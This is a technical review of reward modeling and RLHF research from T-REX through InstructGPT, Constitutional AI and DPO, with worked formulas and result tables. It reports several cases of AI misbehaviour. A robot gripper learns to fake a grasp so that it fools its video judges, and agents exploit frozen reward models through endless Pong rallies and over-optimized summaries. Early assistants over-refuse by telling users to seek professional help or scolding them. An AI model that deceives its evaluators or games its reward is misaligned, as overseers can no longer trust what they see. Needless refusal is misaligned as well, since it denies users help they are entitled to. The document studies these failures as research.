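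For the Atari tests, the demonstrations came from partly trained agents. The table compares the best demonstration with agents that T-REX trained using either a ranking by true score or a ranking by paid online workers, who watched the demonstrations two at a time. Each T-REX figure is the best of three training runs.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | T-REX, workers' ranking | Workers' accuracy |
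|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 3,457 | 63% |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 253 | 88% |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 0 | 59% |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 3 | 78% |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −13 | 80% |
| Qbert | 800 | 32,346 | 66,082 | 76% |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 655 | 80% |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 1,005 | 85% |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of eight games when it used the true ranking, and in five when it used the workers' ranking. Brown and colleagues noted that Ibarz and colleagues had used 3,400 comparisons and much better demonstrations, yet scored lower in Qbert and Seaquest.

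But T-REX trains the agent on a frozen reward, and some of its results show the same weakness as before. In Pong it ended up favoring long games that neither side won, much like the 2017 agent whose feedback had stopped early. In Qbert the learned reward matched the true score poorly, but the agent did well anyway because it found a repeatable trick for luring an enemy off the edge. The demonstrations also came from partly trained agents, which someone with a new task would not have. With recordings of human beginners instead, T-REX beat the best of those players in three games out of five but did badly in Montezuma's Revenge and Ms. Pac-Man.

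In another test, Brown and colleagues replaced the ranking with the order in which a learning agent had produced its attempts, assuming that later ones were better. This worked about as well as the true ranking on most of the robot tasks, so the order of a learner's attempts can sometimes replace a judge's ranking.

### Reward modeling as a research program

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed gradually extending the Atari work to tasks such as running a business. It defined the agent alignment problem as creating agents that behave in accordance with a user's intentions. Its approach, *reward modeling*, separates learning what to achieve from learning how to achieve it. This lets designers check whether the reward model or the policy is at fault when an agent misbehaves, and switch to a better learning algorithm without collecting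 new judgments.

The proposal assumes that a program can learn a user's intentions accurately enough from feedback, and that for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues supported the second assumption with an analogy from computer science. Finding a route that visits every city on a map exactly once may take an enormous search, but anyone can quickly check a proposed route.

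Some tasks are too hard even to judge. Few users could evaluate a new drug molecule, and reading a whole novel to give one judgment would take too long. In *recursive reward modeling*, the user first trains simpler agents to help with the evaluation. For a novel, one assistant might summarize the plot, another check the grammar and another assess how the characters develop. The user judges the novel with their help and trains the writing agent on those judgments. The writing agent can later help evaluate something harder.

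The recursion works only if every assistant's task is easier than the task it helps to judge, and if the assistants together cover everything that matters. If nobody checks whether the plot makes sense, the writing agent may sacrifice the plot to improve everything else. Leike and colleagues suggested that another agent could look for such gaps. They left open whether an assistant's small errors would grow from one level to the next or the process could correct them. They reported no experiments with the recursive version, so in 2018 the idea was reasonable but untested.

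They also called an agent's ability to exploit mistakes in its reward model possibly the greatest weakness of the approach. They set aside the question of whose preferences an agent should follow and considered only one agent with one user.

### Judges who see only the video

In one of the 2017 experiments, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead learned to hold its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The judges approved of this behavior, so the reward network learned to reward it. OpenAI described the failure in its announcement and admitted that an agent could learn to trick its evaluators.

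The allowance for random answers doesn't help here, because it assumes mistakes are equally likely in either direction. A hand in front of the camera misleads every judge in the same direction, so collecting more answers only makes the network more confident in the mistake. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark that used the same formula, acknowledged that ignoring systematic bias in the answers could lead to poor estimates of what people want.

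Judges who watch video clips also can't teach a system about things the clips don't show. The standard rewards for the simulated robots included a penalty for using too much force at the joints. Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty because force isn't visible in a video. That made the comparison with true rewards fair, but someone training a real robot would probably care about the force.

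OpenAI's team fixed the robot hand's false grasp by adding thick white lines to the picture, which helped the judges see depth, but only after somebody had noticed it. Continued feedback also depends on people noticing a problem. They can correct an exploit in Pong because an endless rally looks wrong, but the false grasp looked like a real one to the judges.

Recursive reward modeling was a more general response, because an assistant might notice what the user misses. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed another in 2018, in which two agents debate a question and a person decides whose statements were more true and useful. They hoped that telling the truth would be easier than defending a lie. In an early experiment with images of handwritten digits, debate improved the accuracy of a judge program that could see only a few pixels. Leike and colleagues found this promising but asked whether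 people could still judge accurately if the debaters were better than the judges at persuasion and deception.

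## Reward models for language, 2016 to 2021

Many people who can't translate a sentence can still tell whether a translation reads well, and their ratings cost far less than a professional translation. Facebook, for example, let users give its machine translations one to five stars. While Christiano and colleagues were training agents to play games, translation researchers were trying to train their systems on this kind of feedback.

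The main obstacle was the number of possible outputs, since each rating covers only one. In *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017) estimated that a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10⁹⁴ translations that are 20 words long.

### Translations with a single score

Sokolov, Riezler and Urvoy (2016), in *Bandit Structured Prediction for Learning from Partial Feedback in Statistical Machine Translation*, treated this as a bandit problem. Their system draws one translation at random, according to its current probabilities, and receives one number for how bad it was. The probabilities come from a weighted sum of hand-made features, as in McFadden's logit. After each sentence the system adjusts the weights:

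new w = w − step × loss × (features of this translation − average features)

The average covers all the translations the system might have drawn. Suppose one feature counts idioms translated word for word. If the drawn translation has one such idiom, the average is 0.4, the loss is 0.8 and the step size is 0.5, then that feature's weight falls by 0.5 × 0.8 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.24.

The experiment used a program instead of users to calculate each loss. The program used BLEU, a standard measure of how many word sequences a translation shares with a human one, and hid the human translation from the system. The system had learned from European Parliament debates and had to adapt to news commentary. Its BLEU score rose from 25.8 to 27.1 out of 100, compared with 28.5 for a system trained on full translations of news commentary.

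Later work improved both the feedback and the model. *Stochastic Structured Prediction under Bandit Feedback* (Sokolov, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2016) found that a version that learned from comparisons of two translations converged fastest, because its updates varied least from one sentence to the next. *Bandit Structured Prediction for Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Learning* (Kreutzer, Sokolov and Riezler, 2017) replaced the hand-made features with a neural network and gained up to 5.9 BLEU points, again from simulated feedback.

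Nguyen and colleagues already used the phrase "reinforcement learning from human feedback" in their abstract. Because human ratings are messier than BLEU scores, they distorted the simulated scores to resemble human ones. Rounding the scores to six levels did no harm. Making the simulated rater harsh or generous usually reduced the improvement by less than a tenth. Random noise did the most damage, and noise that matched the variation among real raters reduced the improvement by about 30%.

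### Ratings against comparisons

Julia Kreutzer and others trained a system on 148,000 star ratings that real users of an online shop had given to translated product titles, but it failed to learn from them. In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler suspected that the ratings were unreliable and tested whether comparisons would be better. Sixteen students rated 800 translations from German on a five-point scale, and fourteen others compared the same translations in 400 pairs.

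The table measures agreement by Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance.

| | Five-point ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between people | 0.23 (0.28 after adjustment for harshness) | 0.24 |
| Agreement of people with their own earlier answers | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Ease of the task, from 1 to 10 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| BLEU after training (27.0 before) | 28.1 | 27.8 |

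People found comparing translations slightly easier than rating them. They also repeated their own answers more often when comparing, though the difference in consistency was not statistically significant. People who compared translations agreed with one another no more than people who rated them did. When two translations contain different mistakes, judges have to decide which mistake is worse, and they often disagree.

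The ratings were also easier for a reward model to learn from than the comparisons. This is evidence against the usual case for comparisons, but it comes from about 30 students and very little data. The researchers could also average many people's ratings of each translation, which a company that collects only one judgment per output can't do.

Fitting a reward model to the 800 recorded ratings helped more than training the translation system on them directly. Direct training added 0.5 BLEU points. The reward model could score any number of new translations, and training against it added 1.1 points.

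### Building on a language model

In 2019 researchers began to combine human judgments with pretrained language models. Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, trained a chatbot on a fixed set of recorded conversations. They took the rewards from the conversations themselves, so users didn't have to rate anything. To keep the chatbot from producing nonsense, they penalized it for moving away from a pretrained language model. In live conversations with people, the resulting chatbots did significantly better than those trained with earlier ways of learning from recorded data.

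In *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019) learned a reward from people's ratings of 2,500 summaries of news articles. The usual automatic reward was ROUGE, which measures a summary's overlap with a human-written one. People preferred summaries from a system trained on the learned reward to those from a system trained on ROUGE.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI worked on a larger scale in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They started with GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in web text. They used one copy as the policy and another as the reward model, which had a new final layer that turned the network's internal representation of a text into a single number.

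That final layer computes a weighted sum of features, like the reward functions of Joachims, Abbeel and Ng, but nobody had to specify the features by hand. To predict what comes next in a text, a network has to represent a sentence and its negation differently, whereas word counts barely distinguish them. Labelers only had to provide enough judgments to show which of the network's learned distinctions mattered.

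Labelers at the company Scale AI saw a prompt with four possible outputs and picked the best. Reading the prompt takes time, so a choice among four uses that time better than a choice between two. If the labeler picks output b, the training loss is

loss = −ln [exp(r(x, y_b)) / Σᵢ exp(r(x, yᵢ))]

where x is the prompt, yᵢ are the outputs and r is the reward model's score. This is McFadden's conditional logit. With scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0, the model expects the labeler to pick the first output 61% of the time. The loss is 0.49 if the labeler does so and 2.49 if the labeler picks one of the last two.

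In an early version, Ziegler and colleagues asked labelers for scores from 1 to 10. They dropped the scores because good labelers used the scale differently from one another, and their standards drifted as the policy improved.

### An episode with one reward

The 2017 reward networks scored every moment of a clip and added up the scores, while the reward model for language scores a whole text once. Each token is still an action, but the reward comes only after the last token and is not discounted.

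This simplified preference learning in several ways. Each output receives one score, so adding a constant to every score changes no decision. The outputs being compared all answer the same prompt, so they start from the same state, as most earlier algorithms required. Generating text also requires only the language model, not a simulator or robot.

A single score for a whole output does not indicate which words earned it. If a summary gets a low score because of one wrong name, the learning algorithm needs many other samples to identify the name as the problem. Ziegler and colleagues trained on two million outputs using *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), a policy gradient method that limits how much each update can change the policy.

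### The KL penalty and its optimum

A reward model is reliable only for texts similar to those it learned from. When Ziegler and colleagues trained a policy to write positive text without any other constraint, it produced strings such as "easily easily easily!", which the reward function scored highly. They therefore subtracted a penalty, as Jaques and colleagues had done:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β ln [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

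Here π is the policy, ρ is the original language model, and β sets the size of the penalty. The average of the logarithm over the policy's outputs is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from ρ to π. It is zero if the two give every output the same probability, and grows as the policy concentrates on texts the original model rarely produces.

The best policy under this penalty has a simple formula. For a single prompt, the average penalized reward is

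J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln [π(y) / ρ(y)]

with both sums taken over all possible outputs. Now define another policy,

π*(y) = ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β)

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives r(y) = β ln [π*(y)/ρ(y)] + β ln Z. Substituting this into J cancels ρ and leaves

J(π) = β ln Z − β Σ π(y) ln [π(y) / π*(y)]

The first term is the same for every policy. The sum in the second term is the KL divergence between π and π*, which is never negative and is zero only if the two are identical. So the best policy is π*, which gives each output a probability proportional to its original probability times exp(reward/β). If the original model gave all outputs equal probability and β were 1, this would be the formula that Ziebart and colleagues used for drivers' routes.

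Suppose only two outputs are possible. The original model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, their rewards are 0 and 1, and β is 0.5. The first output keeps a weight of 0.9, and the second gets 0.1 × e² ≈ 0.739. Dividing by the total gives probabilities of about 0.55 and 0.45. The table compares this policy with two others.

| Policy | Probability of the better output | Average reward | Penalty | Total |
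|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Optimum | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Always the better output | 1 | 1 | 1.15 | −0.15 |

The better output's probability would rise to only 0.15 with β at 2, but would exceed 0.999 with β at 0.1. An output that the original model never produces keeps a probability of zero, however high its reward.

The formula also shows how training relies on the old assumption that people choose more consistently when they care more about the difference. A difference of 1 between two Bradley–Terry scores means that labelers prefer the better output at odds of 2.7 to 1. If researchers use these scores as rewards with β at 0.5, training multiplies the model's odds of producing that output rather than the other by 2.7², or 7.4. The size of this change depends on how consistently labelers chose the output, regardless of how much they cared.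 Direct preference optimization later built on the same formula.

In practice, PPO only approaches the optimum. Ziegler and colleagues tested this with a known reward, a program that checked whether text resembled a positive product review. They found a significant gap after two million samples that mostly closed with longer training. For some tasks, they adjusted β during training to reach a chosen divergence, such as 10 nats (units of natural logarithm) for positive text. At 10 nats, a typical output of the trained policy is about e¹⁰, or 22,000, times as likely as under the original model.

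### Good style and copied summaries

Two of the tasks were to continue a passage from a book, one in a positive way and the other with vivid physical description. For each, 5,000 human choices were enough, and 20,000 brought no improvement. Labelers preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's in 88% of cases for positive text and 86% for description. They also preferred the model trained on human choices to one trained on the product review program in 77% of cases. The reward model presumably had little to learn because GPT-2 already represented the mood of a passage.

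Summarization was harder. Ziegler and colleagues collected 60,000 choices for each of two sources, news articles and Reddit posts that included the poster's own short summary. Labelers made most of these choices during training, comparing summaries from the latest version of the policy. The table shows how often labelers preferred the trained model's summaries to each alternative.

| Alternative | Reddit posts | News articles |
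|---|---|---|
| Original model | 96% | 91% |
| Model trained to imitate human summaries | 97% | 80% |
| Human-written summaries | 96% | 84% |
| First three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |

The trained model mostly copied, as the last row shows, and this explains the results in the other rows. On news articles, 98% of the sentences in its summaries came straight from the article, and on Reddit posts 71% did. It had some skill in choosing what to copy, since it skipped openings such as "hi" and "hello", but the original model had skipped them too.

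Copying was a reliable way to produce accurate summaries. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each source. The text supported every statement in 26 and 29 of the copying model's summaries, compared with 8 and 19 for the model trained to imitate people. The researchers told labelers to penalize inaccuracy but gave no instructions about copying. Labelers who checked mainly for copied sentences could also work faster.

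The reward model had learned the labelers' judgments fairly well, but the labelers were judging something different from what the researchers wanted, so more data would not have fixed the problem. Two researchers picked the same output out of four about 60% of the time, while a researcher and a labeler agreed only about 40% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Because the team collected labels while the policy was training, it often discovered bad labeling only after a run had finished.

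### A reversed sign

A programming mistake reversed the sign of the reward while a model was learning to write positive text. Reversing the reward alone would usually produce gibberish, but the mistake also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so training still kept the model close to natural language.

The model therefore learned to write fluent text that labelers would rate poorly. Labelers had been instructed to give very low ratings to sexually explicit continuations, so the model soon wrote only those, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed the problem only after it had ended.

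The formula for the optimum predicts this behavior. In the example with two outputs, reversing the rewards raises the probability of the worse one from 0.9 to 0.985. The better the reward model recognizes bad text, the more precisely a policy trained on the reversed rewards can produce it. Ziegler and colleagues suggested letting any labeler halt a training run, as workers on a Toyota assembly line can stop production by pulling a cord.

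### Closer work with labelers

OpenAI had previously gathered human judgments during training. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues instead sent labelers a large batch of comparisons, retrained the reward model on everything collected so far, trained a new policy and then prepared another batch. Working in batches gave them time to check the labelers' work.

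The team also got to know the labelers. New labelers completed paid training in which they saw the researchers' choices and reasons. They could ask questions in a shared chat room and during office hours. The team dismissed those who performed worst. Before reading a post, labelers wrote down what they understood from each summary alone, which exposed ambiguities they might have missed after reading the post. On one set of comparisons, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, compared with 73% agreement among the researchers themselves.

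Labelers now chose between two summaries, so the loss became the Bradley–Terry form that most later work has used:

loss = −ln σ(r(x, y_better) − r(x, y_worse))

where σ is the logistic function. If the preferred summary's score is 1 point higher, the loss is 0.31, and if it is 1 point lower, the loss is 1.31. The final dataset had about 65,000 comparisons, nearly all judged by one person each. Taking the majority of three labelers would have raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but the team preferred to have three times as many comparisons.

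The policies were versions of GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2. Labelers preferred summaries from a feedback-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to the Reddit posters' own summaries 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large, trained only to imitate the posters' summaries, the figure was 43%. For a feedback-trained model with 6.7 billion parameters, it was about 65% after an adjustment for the model's longer summaries. That model also summarized news articles almost as well as a model trained on news summaries, though it had learned only from Reddit.

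This is strong evidence that comparisons can improve a model beyond the examples it first imitated, but it doesn't show that they are the best use of labelers' time. The comparisons took thousands of hours, and Stiennon and colleagues could not afford to have labelers spend as long writing new, high-quality summaries for a model to imitate.

The team also revisited why labelers liked the first three sentences of a news article so much, examining 20 cases in which labelers had strongly preferred these sentences to the reference summary. In 13, the reference left out a key point, often because its writer assumed that readers had seen the headline. In 10, it contained information that wasn't in the article. So the earlier labelers may have been partly right, at least about news.

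Tests of the reward model gave mixed results. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the larger reward model scored the original higher 97% of the time. But it was biased toward longer summaries. When a labeler had improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the shorter version about 76% of the time, while the reward model scored it higher only about 65% of the time.

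### Over-optimization

Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies against one reward model, with smaller and smaller KL penalties, and asked labelers to judge the summaries. Light training improved the summaries. As training went further, the reward model's predictions kept rising while labelers liked the summaries less, until higher scores went with worse summaries. The most extreme policy, at a KL divergence of about 250 nats, wrote long, peculiar summaries that still gave the rough gist of the post. The team's final policies had divergences of 14 to 18 nats.

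Training a policy on ROUGE fails in the same way, but sooner. Ibarz and colleagues had seen the same failure in Atari games when the reward network was frozen, but human judgments were too expensive for anyone to measure the whole curve precisely.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided the expense of human labeling by having a large "gold" reward model from InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following system, label 100,000 comparisons. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of these comparisons, then optimized against each proxy and used the gold model to score the results.

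They used PPO and a simpler method called *best-of-n*, which generates n outputs and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. Best-of-n requires no training, and its divergence from the original model is known exactly: ln n − (n − 1)/n. If d is the square root of the divergence, the gold scores closely followed

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

In these formulas α and β are fitted constants, and β is unrelated to the KL penalty. The first term describes the early improvement, and the second describes the damage. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, best-of-16 gives a gold score of 0.99. The score peaks at 1.25 with about 1,400 outputs and falls to 1.16 with 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

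Larger proxy reward models and more comparisons both reduced over-optimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Larger policies gained less from the training than smaller ones but did not over-optimize more.

Gao and colleagues left the KL penalty out of most of their experiments. When they included it, the policy reached a higher proxy score at a given divergence but, surprisingly, no higher gold score. The penalty had the same effect on true quality as stopping the training early. They warned that this result might depend on the training settings, so it is weak evidence against using the penalty, but it suggests a penalty can't repair a poor reward model.

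Simple noise can't explain the decline. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are both normally distributed with mean zero and the same variance. An output with a proxy score of 4 then has an expected gold score of 2, and one with a proxy score of 6 has an expected gold score of 3. The expected gold score rises only half as fast as the proxy score, but it never falls. For the gold score to fall, the proxy's errors must differ from such noise, for instance by growing as the policy moves into unfamiliar text.

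Later work has confirmed the general shape more than the exact formula. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods without a separate reward model when GPT-4 judges quality, but that a quadratic function of d fits about as well. Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of the number of comparisons, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still describes accurate scaling laws as a goal.

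Experiments with a gold model also can't reveal errors in the judge, because they measure only how far a proxy departs from the judge, which is correct by definition. By that measure, Ziegler's copied summaries would have counted as a success, because the labelers did prefer them.

### Books, votes and web pages

Three projects in 2021 extended the method. In one, Jeff Wu and colleagues at OpenAI tried a simple form of the solution Leike and colleagues had proposed for texts too long to judge, such as novels. A model summarized short passages of a book, then repeatedly summarized the summaries until one covered everything. Labelers could judge each step without reading the whole book. People who had read the books rated about 5% of the final summaries 6 out of 7, roughly the level of a human-written summary, and about 15% of them 5 out of 7. Many of the rest left out important details, so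 making each step easy to judge did not guarantee a good final summary.

Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic trained a reward model on millions of public comparisons before training it on comparisons from labelers. The public comparisons came from sites such as Stack Exchange, where votes show which answers users prefer. This *preference model pretraining* let the reward model reach a given accuracy with fewer comparisons from labelers.

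Reiichiro Nakano and colleagues at OpenAI built WebGPT, which answered questions by searching the web and quoting its sources, so labelers could check a claim without researching it themselves. Labelers preferred its answers 56% of the time over those written by the people who had demonstrated the task, and 69% of the time over the most popular answers on Reddit. The best version was trained to imitate the demonstrators, without reinforcement learning. It wrote 64 answers to each question and returned the one with the highest reward model score. This keeps the divergence from the imitating model to about 3.2 nats, according to the best-of-n formula.

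## From instruction following to written criteria, 2022 to 2026

The reward models of 2019 to 2021 each covered one kind of task, such as summarizing a post or answering a question with sources. People ask a general assistant for poems, recipes, code and advice, and one reward model has to score responses to all of these requests. GPT-3 could often do such tasks, but it had learned to continue web pages, so it might respond to a question with a list of similar questions.

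### InstructGPT

OpenAI's answer was InstructGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, trained it with the help of about 40 contractors, whom they chose with a screening test. Most of the prompts came from customers who were trying out earlier versions of the model. Training had three stages:

1. **Imitation.** Labelers wrote good responses to about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them.
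2. **Reward modeling.** For 33,000 prompts, labelers ranked between four and nine outputs. A reward model with 6 billion parameters learned from every pair in each ranking, using the Bradley–Terry loss.
3. **Reinforcement learning.** PPO trained the imitating model to raise its reward model score on 31,000 customer prompts, with a KL penalty for moving away from its starting point.

A labeler who reads a prompt once and ranks nine outputs produces 36 pairs, but those pairs are strongly correlated. When the team shuffled the pairs from all prompts together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data. The team fixed this by processing all the pairs from each prompt at once.

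The labelers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A separate group, who had produced none of it, agreed 77.3% of the time and liked InstructGPT about as much. The team also trained reward models on preferences from four fifths of the labelers and tested them on the rest. Accuracy was 69.6%, compared with 72.4% for labelers in the training set, so the reward models had learned mostly shared preferences. But the separate group came from the same vendors as the training labelers. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they had aligned the model to their labelers and themselves rather than to any broader notion of human values.

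In the best-known result, labelers preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of the task. When an answer was supposed to use only the text supplied, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Imitating the labelers' demonstrations had already produced a large part of the improvement before the model was trained on preferences.

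Reinforcement learning also made the model worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation. The team recovered most of the loss by mixing in ordinary training on web text. Labelers also put helpfulness first when they compared outputs for training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, so the reward model learned different priorities from the ones the team cared about most. The team left this problem for later work.

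### Anthropic's weekly comparisons

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. Crowdworkers chatted with a model and saw two possible responses at every turn. In helpfulness conversations, they picked the more helpful and honest response. In *red-teaming* conversations, they tried to provoke bad behavior and picked the more harmful response. The researchers mostly let workers decide what these words meant, and agreed with the workers' choices only about 63% of the time.

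The interface also recorded how strongly workers preferred a response. Bai and colleagues dropped the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally. They had direct, if rough, evidence of how much people cared about a difference, but left the reward model to infer this from inconsistent answers.

Asking annotators to choose the more harmful response backfired, because the data showed what the assistant should not do but contained few examples of a thoughtful reply to a harmful request. The assistant could easily get a high score by refusing, and early versions told users to seek professional help at any sign of displeasure. A reward model trained mainly on either helpfulness or harmlessness did much worse than chance on the other. Training on both worked better, especially in larger models.

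The team's most influential idea was to keep collecting comparisons as the model improved. A reward model trained only on comparisons of mediocre answers has little basis for ranking two good ones. Roughly once a week for about five weeks, the researchers retrained the reward model and the assistant, then had workers compare the new assistant's responses.

| Source of the responses | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons |
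|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Best of several samples, usually 16, according to a reward model | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Assistants trained by reinforcement learning, updated weekly | 22,000 | 0 |

The final reward model predicted 74% of choices correctly for responses from the initial model, 70% for the best-of-several responses and 67% for the weekly assistants. The later comparisons were therefore harder to predict, but they were also more useful for training. In a controlled test, workers clearly preferred an assistant trained on about 44,000 comparisons drawn equally from all three sources to one trained on the same number of comparisons of the initial model's responses. Ibarz and colleagues had found much the same in Atari games, where a reward network did better if people kept answering questions during training.

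### Judges that read principles

Collecting new comparisons for every version of a model is expensive, and a change in the desired behavior can make the old ones useless. By the time Anthropic's researchers decided that evasive answers were bad, they had tens of thousands of red-teaming comparisons that rewarded evasion. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced the human judgments of harm with a language model's. People supplied 16 short principles and some worked examples. Under one principle, the model chose the response that was less harmful and more like what a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would say.

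The method begins with an assistant trained only to be helpful, which usually complies with harmful requests. The assistant is prompted to criticize its response to such a request in light of a randomly chosen principle, then to rewrite the response. After several rounds, a pretrained model learns to imitate the rewritten answers.

That model then produces two responses to each harmful prompt. Another language model receives the conversation, a principle and the two responses, labelled A and B, and assigns a probability to each letter. These probabilities replace a human labeler's choice. Anthropic generated 182,831 harmlessness comparisons this way, mixed them with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, and then followed the usual RLHF procedure.

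Training on the judging model's probabilities instead of its plain choices affected the results. If the model gives A a 60% chance, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores differ by ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. At 99%, they differ by 4.6. When the model wrote out its reasoning before answering, its probabilities were nearly always close to 0 or 100%, and the assistant trained on them gave extreme responses. The researchers got better results by forcing these probabilities into the range from 40% to 60%. They had tuned this range by trial and error, and it partly determined the size of the rewards.

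Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant significantly more harmless than one trained on human labels for harm, and it was almost never evasive. The comparison somewhat favors the new method, because the workers who tested the assistants were told to prefer non-evasive answers and the workers who supplied the human labels were not. But this difference in instructions is also the best argument for written principles, because rewriting a sentence is much faster than collecting 40,000 new judgments. Anyone can also read 16 principles, while nobody can summarize what 40,000 judgments have in common.

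The method didn't prevent over-optimization. With too much training, the assistant scolded users or added phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to its answers. Bai and colleagues also conceded that they had picked the principles ad hoc, and thought a wider group should choose them in future.

### Direct preference optimization

All these systems trained a reward model and then ran reinforcement learning against it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the two steps can be combined into one. Their method, DPO, takes the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, π*, and solves it for the reward:

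r(x, y) = β ln [π*(y|x) / ρ(y|x)] + β ln Z(x)

As before, ρ is the original model and β the size of the penalty. Z(x) is a sum over every possible response to the prompt x, which is far too many to calculate. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so they have the same Z(x) and it cancels:

r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = β ln [π*(y₁|x) / ρ(y₁|x)] − β ln [π*(y₂|x) / ρ(y₂|x)]

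The earlier example with two outputs is an easy check. The original model gave them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, their rewards were 0 and 1, and β was 0.5. The best policy had probabilities of about 0.55 and 0.45. Working backward from these probabilities,

0.5 × [ln(0.45/0.1) − ln(0.55/0.9)] = 0.5 × [1.50 + 0.49] ≈ 1

which is the original difference in rewards. A trained language model, compared with the model it started from, therefore implies a reward function. Researchers can put that implied reward straight into the usual loss and adjust the language model itself:

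loss = −ln σ(β ln [π(y_better|x) / ρ(y_better|x)] − β ln [π(y_worse|x) / ρ(y_worse|x)])

At the start, π equals ρ, so both logarithms are zero and the implied prediction is that labelers will choose each output half the time. Suppose they choose the second output 73% of the time, as a reward difference of 1 implies. Each comparison raises the probability of the winner relative to the loser, with a larger change when the result is less expected, as in an Elo update. Training settles when the implied prediction is also 73%, which happens at probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, the same policy that reinforcement learning would have reached.

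DPO doesn't require a separate reward model, generating new text during training, or the extra network that PPO uses to estimate future rewards. It still needs the comparisons and a copy of the original model. Training with DPO is close to ordinary supervised learning, which made preference training practical for small research groups.

In the first tests, on models with at most 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO. GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries of Reddit posts better than human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. When people compared the two methods' summaries directly, they chose DPO's 58% of the time.

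### Where the equivalence breaks down

Later comparisons were less favorable to DPO. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) used both methods to train models with 13 billion parameters on the same five datasets. PPO scored an average of 0.7 points higher across a set of benchmarks. It led by 2.9 points in coding, 2.3 in safety and 1.3 in reasoning, but trailed by 2.5 in truthfulness. The choice of data mattered far more. With DPO alone, the average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 depending on the dataset.

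The DPO loss depends only on the responses that appear in the training data, although the derivation assumes that the data determine the whole policy. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) gives an example with three possible outputs, in which people prefer the first to the second and the original model never produces the third. A policy with probabilities of 0.1, 0 and 0.9 minimizes the DPO loss because it makes the first output infinitely more likely than the second, even though nobody judged the third. Under PPO, the KL penalty for producing that third output would be infinite.

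The derivation also assumes that the model can represent any set of probabilities, which a real network can't. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, construct a case with three responses whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The model has only one adjustable number, θ, and gives the responses probabilities in proportion to e^θ, e^−θ and 1. Raising θ makes the first response more likely and the second, which is the best, less likely.

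Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between the first response and the third. People prefer the first, so DPO raises θ. With β at 1, it stops near θ = 1, where the three responses have probabilities of 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. The average reward has fallen from 2 to about 1.85, and the second response, which is the best, has become the least likely, even though the only errors in the labels are the usual Bradley–Terry noise. A separate reward model could have learned from the few other comparisons that the second response was best, and reinforcement learning would then have lowered θ. Gopalan and colleagues add variables to DPO that correct for this.

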